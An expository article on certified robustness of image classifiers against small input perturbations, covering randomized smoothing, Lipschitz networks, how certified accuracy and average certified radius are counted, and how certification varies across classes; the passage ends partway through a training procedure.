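# Certified accuracy when the attacker chooses the weakest natural inputs

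## What a robustness certificate says and how certified accuracy is counted

A robustness certificate guarantees that a classifier's answer stays the same for every input within a stated distance of one particular input. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of several classes. Research on certificates grew out of the discovery, around 2013, that a change too small for a person to notice can make an image-recognition network give a different answer. Papers usually summarize their certificates as one percentage, the certified accuracy.

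A certified accuracy of 70% means that for 70 of every 100 test images, the classifier answers correctly and no change of the stated size can alter that answer. The other 30 have no such guarantee, either because the classifier already gets them wrong or because the proof does not cover changes that large. An attacker who can pick any image will pick one of these 30, while one who must use whatever image comes along will usually get one of the 70.

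A natural input is an input as it occurs in the world or in a test set, before any attacker changes it, and the one that an attacker begins from is the starting point. Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022), in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, define an adversarial example as a changed input x′ that meets two conditions:

d(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x) ≠ f(x′)

Here x is the natural input, f is the classifier, d is a distance measure, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker is assumed to make. In one well-known case, a network labels a photograph of a panda correctly but labels it a gibbon after someone adds noise that no viewer would see.

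The results below all use the l2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every pixel value. With pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, an l2 change of 1.0 is enough to alter one pixel by the full 255 brightness steps or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each, according to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). An l2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image alters each value by about a third of one brightness step.

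A classifier that withstands one set of attacks may still fail against others, and many defences that passed such tests were later broken by stronger attacks. A certificate covers every change to an input within a given distance, including changes that no known attack would find. This distance is the input's certified radius. The radius counts as zero if the classifier gets the input wrong or declines to answer, and an input is uncertified if its radius is below ε.

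### Randomized smoothing

The most widely used way to get certificates for large networks is randomized smoothing. It wraps an existing network, the base classifier, in a majority vote. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to the input many times over, runs the base classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the class with the most votes. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. To certify one input, Cohen and colleagues proceed as follows:

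1. Make 100 noisy copies, run the base classifier on them, and take the most common answer as the candidate class.
2. Make N fresh copies (they used 100,000) and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Turn the count into a lower confidence bound on p_A, the top-class probability, which is the chance that the base classifier gives the winning class on a noisy copy. The bound may exceed the true p_A with probability at most α, usually 0.001.
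4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 because a standard normal variable falls below 1.28 with probability 0.9. With σ = 0.5, a bound of 0.6 gives a radius of 0.13, a bound of 0.9 gives 0.64, and a bound of 0.999 gives 1.55. Raising the bound on the vote from 0.9 to 0.999, an increase of less than 0.1, more than doubles the radius.

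The number of copies matters most when the vote is close. If 60 of 100 copies go to the winner, the lower bound is about 0.44, so the procedure abstains. If 60,000 of 100,000 do, the bound is about 0.595 and the radius is 0.12. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives a version of the algorithm that records an abstention as a radius of zero.

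A perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The certifier uses no information about the base classifier except p_A, so the radius must hold for the worst base classifier that would produce that p_A. This classifier divides the space in two with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Its winner's share falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation. The share stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is the certified radius. The argument doesn't depend on the network's architecture, so the method works on very large networks.

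The same argument explains why a certified radius can be much smaller than the true robust radius, since real networks are rarely the worst case. Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier whose smoothed version gives the same answer everywhere, yet whose certified radius at one point is arbitrarily close to zero. An uncertified input therefore lacks a proof of safety, but an attack on it may not exist.

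The certified radius also has a ceiling, because even if all N copies vote for the same class, the data cannot show that p_A equals 1. The best available lower bound is then α^(1/N). For α = 0.001 and N = 100,000, this is 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8. No input, however easy, can therefore get a radius above 3.8σ, which is 0.95 at σ = 0.25 and 1.9 at σ = 0.5. The ceiling rises slowly with more samples, from 3.2σ for 10,000 copies to about 4.3σ for a million.

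Raising σ also increases the maximum radius that can be certified, but it makes the noisy copies harder to recognise. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes, the 2019 classifier with σ = 0.25 classified 77% of test images correctly and certified 42% at a radius of 0.5. It certified none at a radius of 1.0, which is above its maximum. With σ = 1.0, it certified 22% at a radius of 1.0 but classified only 47% correctly.

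A smoothing certificate applies to an ideal smoothed classifier that uses the exact vote shares, but a deployed system estimates those shares from a limited number of noisy copies of the input. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius may be able to bring the vote close to a tie. The deployed system will then often abstain, though it will rarely give a wrong answer.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) raises a different objection, that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that reducing this chance takes many more samples. The claim about samples seems overstated. With N fixed at 100,000 samples, cutting the chance of a false certificate, α, from 0.1% to 0.0001% lowers the largest certifiable radius only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ, and Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy hardly changes with α.

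Computing time is the more serious complaint. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds, and *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 would take over 1,500 GPU-hours. Chen and colleagues cut one ImageNet run from 962 minutes to 250 by using fewer copies where this would shrink the radius least, and the radius fell by at most 0.05. Most researchers certify only a small subset; the 2019 ImageNet results are based on 500 images.

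### Deterministic certificates

Deterministic methods need no sampling and have no failure rate. Exact verifiers translate the network and the budget into a system of constraints, and a solver either proves that no change within ε flips the answer or finds one that does. This problem is NP-complete for common networks, so exact verification does not scale. Bound propagation is faster but less exact. It passes the whole set of permitted inputs through the network, computes an outer approximation of the possible values at each layer, and issues a certificate if the same class has the highest score everywhere in the final approximation. A loose approximation can miss valid certificates but never produces a false one. Lipschitz methods bound how fast the network's scores can change as the input moves. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule that if the scores move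 at most L times as far as the input in l2 distance, then the winning score's lead over the runner-up, divided by √2·L, is a valid radius. With L = 1 and a lead of 0.4, the radius is 0.28. For a standard network, the easily computed estimate of L, the product of the constants of all its layers, is usually so large that the radii become tiny. Designers therefore build networks from layers with L = 1 and train them to give the winning class a large lead, so that a single ordinary run yields both the answer and its radius.

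### Counting certified accuracy

Certified accuracy at ε is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least ε. Suppose ten test images have radii of 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5, where the two zeros mark misclassified images. Five images have a radius of at least 0.5, so certified accuracy at 0.5 is 50%. At 0.25 it is 70%, and at 1.0 it is 20%.

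Every misclassified input has a radius of zero, so certified accuracy at any ε above zero is the share of inputs with a radius of at least ε. A full curve of certified accuracy against ε therefore shows the distribution of radii. A single percentage is one point on that curve, so the 50% would not change if the images at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 all dropped to zero. Some papers also report the average certified radius (ACR), here 0.57, which a few large radii can raise.

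With smoothing, a small share of the counted certificates may be false, since each can fail with probability α. Cohen and colleagues derive a correction for this. At 99.9% confidence, it lowers a result of 49% on 500 images by about one percentage point. They consider the difference negligible and omit the correction, as later papers generally do.

Certified accuracy relies on the test labels to check that a prediction is correct. As Brau and colleagues stress, the certificate establishes only that the prediction is stable. A network that confidently reads a stop sign as a speed limit can receive a large radius for that reading, and the certificate then guarantees that it will keep misreading the sign under every change within that radius. On a test set, the label shows that the prediction is wrong, so it is not counted. A system in use has no labels, and Brau and colleagues write that no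 current approach comes close to certifying correctness there. A large radius on an incoming image therefore adds no evidence that the answer is right beyond what the classifier's ordinary accuracy already suggests.

The formal definition of an adversarial example has the same gap, because it requires a perturbation to change the classifier's answer. An image that the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation is therefore not an adversarial example, though it may be just as useful to an attacker.

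### Levels reached so far

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 49% at an l2 radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. At the time, no other kind of certified defence had worked on ImageNet.

Much of the later progress in smoothing came from denoising. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues put a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, in front of a strong pretrained classifier, so that the classifier could vote on cleaned-up copies. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports a certified accuracy of 64.4% for this method on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, with σ fixed at 0.5. The paper's own method chooses σ separately for each input and reaches 60.6% at that radius, compared with 55.8% for an earlier method of the same kind. At a radius of 2.0 it still reaches 17.0%, while the fixed σ of 0.5 certifies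 nothing because the radius is above the maximum it can certify.

These levels are recent but probably not records. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reports state-of-the-art results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They observed that the denoiser misestimates the noise, so the classifier receives slightly distorted images, and they trained the classifier on the worst of these distortions.

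Among deterministic methods, Hu and colleagues report the highest figures for Lipschitz networks on both datasets. The largest ImageNet version of their network, LipNeXt, has two billion parameters. The best CIFAR-10 version has 512 million and was trained partly on images from a diffusion model. The table splits each result into inputs that the classifier gets wrong or abstains on, inputs that it gets right but with too small a radius, and certified inputs.

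| Classifier | Test set | ε (l2) | Wrong or abstained | Right, radius below ε | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | ImageNet | 0.5 | 33% | 18% | 49% |
| Denoised smoothing, measured by Sun and colleagues | ImageNet | 0.5 | 25.6% | 10.0% | 64.4% |
| Same classifier | ImageNet | 1.0 | 25.6% | 22.0% | 52.4% |
| LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | 0.14 | 43.0% | 15.8% | 41.2% |
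| LipNeXt, separately trained | ImageNet | 1.0 | 59.0% | 18.6% | 22.4% |
| Denoised smoothing, measured by Sun and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 13.4% | 29.6% | 57.0% |
| LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 7.3% | 11.0% | 81.7% |
| Same classifier | CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 7.3% | 36.9% | 55.8% |

The budgets of 0.14 and 0.42 are 36/255 and 108/255, which are customary for Lipschitz networks. The two ImageNet figures for LipNeXt come from two different networks, each trained for its own radius, so no single classifier achieves both. Papers on smoothing also tend to report results for the best σ at each radius, although a deployed system usually has to use one σ for all radii. The same ε also allows a different change per value on the two test sets. Spread over a CIFAR-10 image, an ε of 0.5 is a little over two brightness steps per value, about seven times as much as on ImageNet.

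At a radius of 1.0 on ImageNet, smoothing certifies more than twice as many images as LipNeXt. Part of that gap may be because denoised smoothing can use large pretrained models off the shelf, while LipNeXt was trained on ImageNet from scratch.

For an attacker who can choose any image, the two middle columns matter more than the last. In every ImageNet row, inputs that the classifier gets wrong or abstains on make up more than half of the uncertified share. On CIFAR-10, they make up less than half. LipNeXt fails to certify 44% of images at 0.42, but it classifies about five in six of those correctly. An attacker who starts from a correctly classified image still has to find a perturbation that works.

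## How certified radii are spread over inputs and what averages hide

Some images that are not certified at ε have a radius just below ε, while others have no certified radius. Both lower certified accuracy at ε by the same amount, but the full distribution of radii shows the difference between them.

The table below shows how certified radii are distributed for three classifiers on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, where no radius can exceed 1.9. The shares are calculated from the certified accuracies in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025). Gaussian training, the method of Cohen and colleagues, trains the base classifier on images with random noise added. CAT-RS, a training method from 2023, produces more large radii. Sun and colleagues designed the third method, which concentrates on easy images, to test their criticism of the average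 certified radius (ACR).

| Certified radius | Gaussian training | CAT-RS | Easy-image training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (wrong or abstained) | 31.3% | 37.7% | 40.7% |
| Above 0, below 0.5 | 23.0% | 11.8% | 9.7% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 22.0% | 12.0% | 10.7% |
| 1.0 to 1.5 | 14.3% | 11.4% | 9.9% |
| 1.5 to 1.9 | 9.4% | 27.1% | 29.0% |
| ACR | 0.562 | 0.757 | 0.760 |

Under Gaussian training, the positive radii are spread fairly evenly up to about 1.0 and then thin out. The other two classifiers have more images with a radius of zero, fewer with mid-range radii, and over a quarter with radii near the ceiling. With easy-image training, 23.0% of all test images have radii between 1.75 and 1.9.

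Some inputs have a certified radius of zero because of the proof rather than the classifier. The usual radius, σΦ⁻¹(p_A), allows for all the losing votes going to a single class, so it is never positive when the winner's share, p_A, is one half or less. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that a bound based on the two leading classes, (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_B is the runner-up's share, can still be positive there. For example, if the winner gets 45% of the votes, the runner-up gets 25%, and several other classes divide the rest, the usual method abstains, while the two-class bound gives a radius of 0.27σ, or 0.14 at σ = 0.5.

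The number of copies, N, affects both ends of the distribution. With 1,000 copies instead of 100,000, an image needs about 55% of the votes to get any radius, compared with 50.5%, and the ceiling falls from 3.8σ to 2.5σ. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) derives scaling laws showing that a hundredth or even a thousandth of the usual number of copies is enough, with minimal loss. The size of the loss must depend on where the images' radii fall in the distribution. For the easy-image classifier in the table, the lower ceiling alone would cut ACR by almost a quarter, from 0.76 to at most 0.58.

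Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, used an exact verifier to find each image's true robust radius for 12 small networks that classify MNIST handwritten digits. They measured a change to an image by its largest effect on any single pixel, the l∞ distance. For each image, they searched 200 values of ε, the limit on this distance, between 0.001 and 0.399 for the largest one the network provably withstands. They left out misclassified images, so no image in their distributions has a radius of zero.

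For 11 of the 12 networks, the radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the radii follow a bell curve. This distribution has many small values and a long tail of large ones, so the mean radius is larger than the median. The evidence for this exact shape is modest, because each sample held at most 100 images and the statistical test can reject a log-normal shape but cannot confirm one. Most networks trained on adversarial examples did not fit a log-normal distribution. An image with a small radius under one network usually had a small radius under the others too, although this pattern was weaker on test images. In a separate study of MNIST classifiers, Bosman, Münz and colleagues also found that the distribution usually differs significantly between classes.

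### From vote share to radius

The function Φ⁻¹, which turns a vote share into a radius, gets steeper as the share approaches 1. Sun and colleagues calculate that, for N = 100,000, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7σ to the radius, the same amount as raising it from 0 to 0.76. All of the gain in the second case comes after p_A passes one half.

The slope of the radius with respect to p_A is σ/φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A)), where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. It is 2.5σ when p_A is 0.5, 5.7σ at 0.9, 38σ at 0.99 and 297σ at 0.999. One extra correct vote in a thousand therefore adds over a hundred times as much radius to an image with p_A near 0.999 as to one with p_A near 0.5.

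These large radii are valid certificates. An image with a radius of 1.5 withstands changes twice as large as an image with a radius of 0.75. The extra votes may also be hard to win, because going from 0.99 to 0.999 means removing nine errors out of ten. But averaging the radii can hide a loss of protection. If an attacker's budget is 0.5, raising one image's radius from 1.2 to 1.9 gives no extra protection against that attacker, yet in the average it offsets another image's radius falling from 0.7 to zero.

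### The case against the average certified radius

Average certified radius (ACR) equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, so a gain of one percentage point between radii 1.5 and 1.6 raises ACR as much as the same gain between 0 and 0.1. Sun and colleagues reviewed papers on general smoothing methods at four leading conferences from 2020 to 2024 and found ten that modified the base classifier and claimed the best results so far. Eight of them reported ACR, and seven based the claim on ACR without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

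Their first objection is a theorem that a classifier giving the same answer to every input can reach an arbitrarily large ACR. Suppose there are K classes and the classifier always names the most common one. At least 1/K of the test images belong to that class. Noise never changes the answer, so p_A is 1 for these images and their certified radius is the ceiling, σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N)). ACR is therefore at least this ceiling divided by K, and the ceiling rises without limit as N grows.

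However, the constant classifier's ACR rises so slowly with N, the number of noisy copies of each image, that the theorem has little direct relevance to published rankings. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 and N = 100,000, its ACR is only 0.19. Matching the 0.76 in the table would take more than 10⁵² copies of each image.

With two classes, the problem appears at ordinary budgets. Sun and colleagues compare two hypothetical classifiers on a test set split evenly between the classes, using σ = 1 and α = 0.001. One always predicts the same class, so it is right on half the images. The other is right on every image, with p_A = 0.9.

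| Noisy copies per image | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, p_A = 0.9 on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking flips twice, although neither classifier has changed. Above 200 copies, the constant classifier stays ahead. At N = 100,000, its ACR is about 1.9 and the other classifier's is about 1.3. At that N, an attacker with a budget of 1.0 would find half the images uncertified under the constant classifier and none under the other.

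To see whether real training methods show the same tendency, Sun and colleagues measured p_A, defined here as the share of an image's noisy copies that the base classifier labels correctly, for every CIFAR-10 test image under several methods. At all three noise levels, the methods with higher ACR left more images with p_A near 0, and more with p_A near 1, than Gaussian training did. Gaussian training had the largest share of images with p_A above any threshold between 0.5 and about 0.65. The pattern on ImageNet was similar.

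They also compared how strongly easy and hard images influence training. An image's gradient determines how far it moves the network's parameters in one training step. At σ = 0.5, the average gradient of easy images, those with p_A above one half, was 0.45 times that of hard images under Gaussian training and 4.28 times under CAT-RS. This ratio is only a rough measure of which images a method concentrates on, and it does not track ACR closely. The SmoothAdv method had a ratio of 1.00 and an ACR of 0.68, while the Consistency method had a lower ratio (0.78) but a higher ACR (0.72).

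If ACR depends mainly on easy images, then a method that neglects hard ones should score well. Sun and colleagues built such a method by making three changes to Gaussian training:

- Part of the way through training, they discarded every image whose p_A was below a threshold of 0.4 or 0.5. This left 91% of the training images at σ = 0.25, 80% at σ = 0.5 and 58% at σ = 1.0.
- They trained more often on images with a larger estimated radius.
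- They replaced some of the random noise with noise of the same length that causes an error, so that the network could still learn from images it almost always got right.

The new method reached an average certified radius (ACR) of 0.564, 0.760 and 0.844 at the three noise levels, compared with 0.562, 0.757 and 0.815 for CAT-RS, the previous best. The first two margins are too small to mean much, since the new method averaged 0.561 and 0.759 over three training runs, but its lead at σ = 1.0 is clear. On ImageNet, it did not beat the best earlier methods, but it achieved between 85% and 97% of their gain over Gaussian training.

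At σ = 0.5, replacing Gaussian training with the new method raised the average certified radius (ACR) by 35% but lowered the share of correctly classified images from 68.7% to 59.3%, so more images had a certified radius of zero. The share of images left uncertified against an attacker with a budget of 0.25 also rose, from 42.4% to 45.2%. At a budget of 0.5, the new method left fewer images uncertified than Gaussian training did, 50.4% compared with 54.3%.

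In the experiments, neglecting hard images did not always increase the number of images with a certified radius of zero. At σ = 0.5, Sun and colleagues found that discarding and reweighting together raised ACR from 0.525 to 0.672, accuracy from 65.7% to 68.5%, and certified accuracy at every radius tested. Accuracy fell only when they added the error-causing noise. At σ = 1.0, however, discarding alone cut accuracy from 51.5% to 46.8%.

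CAT-RS also improved ACR on ImageNet, but without this harm. At σ = 1.0, its ACR was 1.071, compared with 0.875 for Gaussian training. It classified 43.6% of images correctly, the same as Gaussian training, and certified more images at every larger radius tested. A higher ACR can therefore come with or without harm to the weakest images, and nobody can tell which from the average alone.

Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made progress at large radii. At a radius of 1.5 on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, CAT-RS certifies 27.1% of images, almost three times as many as Gaussian training. Someone who expects changes that large has good reason to choose CAT-RS, even though it leaves more images with a radius of zero. Certified accuracy at a fixed ε also avoids this flaw, because any radius beyond ε adds nothing to the score.

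Sun and colleagues recommend comparing training methods by the best certified accuracy at each radius across all values of σ. This fairly shows what a method can achieve at a chosen radius, but the combined curve can make the share of images with a radius of zero look too small. In their later paper on choosing σ for each input, they measured denoised smoothing on CIFAR-10 and found the best accuracy at radius 0, 86.6%, with σ = 0.25, and the best certified accuracy at radius 1.0, 28.6%, with σ = 0.5. A reader who took both figures to describe one classifier would think that 13.4% of images had a radius of zero, but the share for the classifier with σ = 0.5 is 26.5%.

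Research practice has only partly changed. The main results in that later paper are certified accuracies at each radius, with no ACR. But when the researchers trained the network that selects σ, they left out images with a zero radius at every candidate σ, because such images cannot show which σ is best. Hedayatnia and colleagues still listed a record ACR among their contributions a few months after the critique appeared at a conference.

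### Equal certified accuracy, different lower tails

Certified accuracy at one ε has a blind spot of its own. Suppose that two models certify the same ten images, with these radii:

- Model A: 0.40, 0.42, 0.45, 0.55, 0.55, 0.60, 0.60, 0.65, 0.65, 0.70
- Model B: 0, 0, 0, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90, 0.90, 1.00, 1.10, 1.20

Both models have a certified accuracy of 70% at ε = 0.5. ACR is 0.56 for model A and 0.66 for model B, so a ranking by ACR puts model B first. But model A does better in the lower tail, the images with the smallest radii. An attacker must change an image by more than 0.40 to have any chance against model A. If the three images with radius zero under model B are misclassified, the attacker only has to submit one of them unchanged.

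The difference also matters if ε turns out to be wrong. At a budget of 0.3, model A certifies every image and model B certifies all but three. At 0.8, model A certifies none and model B certifies six. Which model is safer depends on how large a change the attacker can make, so the shared figure of 70% isn't enough to choose between them.

*RRISE* reports a similar contrast between two real networks that predict the smoothed vote shares in a single run, so they need no noisy copies in use. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, the older network gave the right answer with a positive radius for 72.8% of test images, and the new one did so for 70.3%. But the older network's lower bound on p_A was between 0.5 and 0.75 for 67.6% of the images, compared with 16.1% for the new network. A bound in that range means a radius of at most 0.17. Both networks' certificates held with only 75% confidence, instead of the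 usual 99.9%.

### What other summaries reveal

The full curve of certified accuracy against radius would show how models A and B differ. With smoothing, it takes almost no extra computation, because the certification procedure already returns a radius for every image. Its main limit is that it holds for only one choice of σ, N and α. A company that can only process 100 noisy copies per image cannot read its own results directly from a curve made with 100,000.

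For this reason, Sun and colleagues suggest publishing the distribution of p_A, measured with a large N. A user can convert it into a radius curve for any smaller budget without running the model again. At σ = 1.0 with N = 100 and α = 0.01, an image needs a p_A of at least 0.81 to get a radius of 0.5. Under their own method, 31.6% of CIFAR-10 images reach that level, so that is the expected certified accuracy. With N = 100,000 and α = 0.001, certified accuracy was 36.5%.

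The distribution of p_A also shows differences among images that all have a radius of zero. An image whose correct class gets 48% of the votes might rise above one half with a little more training, but if that class gets only 1%, the classifier is confidently wrong. Sun and colleagues call one model better than another only if, at every threshold from 0.5 to 1, it has the larger share of images with p_A above that threshold. Many pairs of models cannot be ranked this way. At σ = 0.5, their own model has the highest ACR of those compared but ranks last at thresholds below 0.75.

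Vote shares can also show changes that radii do not. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025), a radius is a whole number because it counts changed tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes. Increasing the number of samples from 100,000 to a million raised the average lower bound on p_A, but not enough to bring any prompt's radius to the next whole number, so the average radius stayed the same.

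A low quantile is the most direct single number for describing the lower tail. In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues propose reporting the radius that all but a small share of inputs, such as 5%, reach. A safety engineer can then choose a tolerable share of failures instead of guessing an ε. A 5% quantile is hard to estimate from a small test set, however, because only five images in a hundred lie below it.

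Their definition covers only correctly classified inputs, and this choice can reverse a comparison. Interpolating the CIFAR-10 results at σ = 0.5 gives a 5% quantile among correctly classified images of about 0.08 for Gaussian training and 0.16 for easy-image training. Easy-image training looks twice as good partly because it misclassifies many images that would have had small radii, which excludes them from the quantile. If misclassified images are assigned a radius of zero, the 5% quantile is zero for both classifiers, as it is for any classifier with accuracy below 95%.

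A quantile among correctly classified images is therefore only informative alongside the share of all images with a certified radius of zero. With Gaussian training, 31.3% of images are at zero and the quantile is 0.08. With easy-image training, 40.7% are at zero and the quantile is 0.16. An attacker who can submit a misclassified image unchanged benefits from the higher share at zero. The quantile matters more if the attacker must start from a correctly classified image.

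## How certified robustness differs between classes and groups

An attacker can do better than the average without knowing the certified radius of any single image. It is often enough to know which kind of image tends to be weak, and classes are the simplest kinds to compare. Overall certified accuracy is a weighted mean of the figures for the separate classes:

A(ε) = w₁A₁(ε) + w₂A₂(ε) + … + w_K A_K(ε)

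Here K is the number of classes, A_c(ε) is the certified accuracy among images of class c, and w_c is that class's share of the test set. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so every w_c is 0.1.

Certified accuracy for a single class can be far from the average over all classes. In *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested a CIFAR-10 classifier with Gaussian training and σ = 0.5. At a radius of 0.5, overall certified accuracy was 41.4%, but the class with the lowest certified accuracy (the worst class) reached 14%, so the other nine averaged 44.4%. At a radius of 1.0, certified accuracy was 23.4% overall and 2% for the worst class.

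An attacker with a budget of 0.5 who picks a test image at random has a 58.6% chance of getting an uncertified one. Picking at random from the weakest class instead raises the chance to 86%. With a budget of 1.0, the same change raises it from 76.6% to 98%. The attacker may not need access to the classifier to find the weak class, because the same classes tend to be weak under different training methods. On CIFAR-10, they are usually cats and dogs.

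Overall certified accuracy can be high even when one class is very weak. If every image is certified in nine of ten equally sized classes and none is certified in the tenth, overall certified accuracy is 90%. If only one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes fails this way, it is 99.9%.

### Why smoothing costs some classes more than others

Smoothing itself may cause part of the difference. A classifier divides the possible inputs into decision regions, one for each answer. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) proved in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* that smoothing shrinks any bounded region once σ is large enough.

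Suppose one class's region is a ball of radius R surrounded by another class. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ moves a point in d dimensions by about σ√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so at σ = 0.5 nearly every noisy copy lands about 28 units from the original. If R is smaller than this, most noisy copies of even the central image fall outside the ball, so the smoothed classifier predicts the surrounding class for every input and never the inner one.

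If R is somewhat larger, most noisy copies of the central image still land inside the region, but most copies of an image at the edge land outside because the boundary curves away from it. A flat boundary would leave exactly half of the copies on each side, so a region that fills half the space does not shrink. Mohapatra and colleagues also analysed cone-shaped regions, which extend without limit in one direction. The tip of the cone recedes in proportion to σ, and it recedes faster if the cone is narrow.

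Every possible CIFAR-10 image lies within 27.7 units of a uniform mid-grey. Mohapatra and colleagues deduce that a class whose region stays inside such a ball has no certifiable images left by σ = 0.71, whatever the number of pixels. But in networks trained on noisy images, the weakest class still keeps a fifth of its images at σ = 1.0, which suggests that these networks' class regions extend well beyond the range of ordinary pixel values.

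The effect is extreme when the classifier is not trained on noise. Mohapatra and colleagues smoothed such a classifier on CIFAR-10. Before smoothing, its accuracy ranged from 78% to 96% across the classes. After smoothing at σ = 0.5, one class had an accuracy of 98% and at least eight had 0%. The smoothed classifier gave almost every image the same label, like the constant classifier in Sun and colleagues' argument against ACR. On ImageNet, smoothing at σ = 0.25 reduced the accuracy of the median class from 78% to 10%.

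Training on noise narrows the gap between classes but doesn't close it. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with the same σ for training and smoothing. These are the smoothed classifier's accuracies with no attack, so certified accuracy at any useful radius is lower.

| σ | Accuracy, lowest class | Accuracy, highest class | ACR | Mean radius of correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.28 | 0.34 |
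| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| 2.00 | 5.4% | 53.2% | 0.38 | 1.40 |

As σ increases from 0.12 to 1.0, ACR rises from 0.28 to 0.50, while accuracy in the lowest class falls from 67.8% to 20.8%. ACR is almost the same at σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0, so someone choosing σ by ACR would miss that the lowest class loses half of its correctly classified images between them. At σ = 1.0, the classifier correctly classified 22% of cats and 68% of ships.

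Training on more noisy copies of each image helped only up to a point. At σ = 0.5, increasing the number of copies from one to 25 raised the lowest class accuracy from 46% to 52%, but using 50 copies lowered it to 0%. The lowest class also did worse with 50 copies than with 25 at every other σ.

These experiments establish the gap more firmly than its cause, because the theorems are about idealized balls and cones, and cats are hard to classify even without noise. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) found in *To be Robust or to be Fair* that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network misclassified 11.3% of cats and 1.8% of cars. Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, raised these errors to 34.8% and 6.1%. Under attack, the adversarially trained network recognised about two thirds of the cars but only 17% of the cats. Xu and colleagues also tested randomized smoothing at an l2 radius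 of 0.5, and certified error was again high for cats and dogs and low for cars and ships.

One explanation for the pattern uses a model of two classes, each a bell-shaped cloud of points, one more spread out than the other. The straight boundary that makes the fewest errors misclassifies more of the wide class than of the compact one. The boundary that makes the fewest errors under attack lies even closer to the wide class, so it misclassifies more of the wide class and less of the compact class than the first boundary does.

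In Xu and colleagues' model the spread-out class suffers, whereas smoothing alone should hurt the compact one. These results are compatible because the model describes how training moves the boundary, while the shrinking theorems describe how smoothing changes an existing boundary. Mohapatra and colleagues themselves argue that training on noise enlarges compact classes, which can crowd out the others at high σ. The shape of a class therefore doesn't reliably predict whether it will be the weakest, so a developer has to measure each class.

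### Training for the weakest class

Jin and colleagues designed a training method to raise accuracy on the class where it is lowest. The method uses a confusion matrix, a table with one column for each true class and one row for each predicted class. Each entry is the share of the true class's images that the classifier assigns to the predicted class. Entries for correct predictions are set to zero, so each column adds up to that class's error rate.

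The method penalizes the largest eigenvalue of this matrix, or strictly its largest singular value, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. With two classes, this value is the larger of the two error rates. If the classifier gets 10% of one class and 40% of the other wrong, the value is 0.40. If it gets 25% of each wrong, the average error is the same but the value is 0.25. Reducing this value therefore favours even error rates, while reducing the average does not.

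Jin and colleagues prove that the worst class's error rate on new images is at most μ times this value on the training set, plus a term that depends on the network's weights and the amount of training data. The bound covers the smoothed classifier's ordinary errors but not its certified accuracy at a positive radius, so the evidence for an improvement there comes from experiments.

The factor μ can be as large as √K, or about 3.2 for ten classes. In tests on 10,000 randomly generated matrices of each size, μ was close to 1, but a random matrix has errors spread over all the classes. Suppose one class has a 40% error rate and every other class is perfect. If the errors are spread evenly over the nine other classes, the largest singular value is only 0.13. If they all go to one other class, it is 0.40. The penalty is weakest when a single class stands out and its errors are scattered.

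The training procedure has three steps, repeated for each pass through the training data:

1. Fill in the confusion matrix for the training images, using 100 samples of noise. Near-misses count as errors too.
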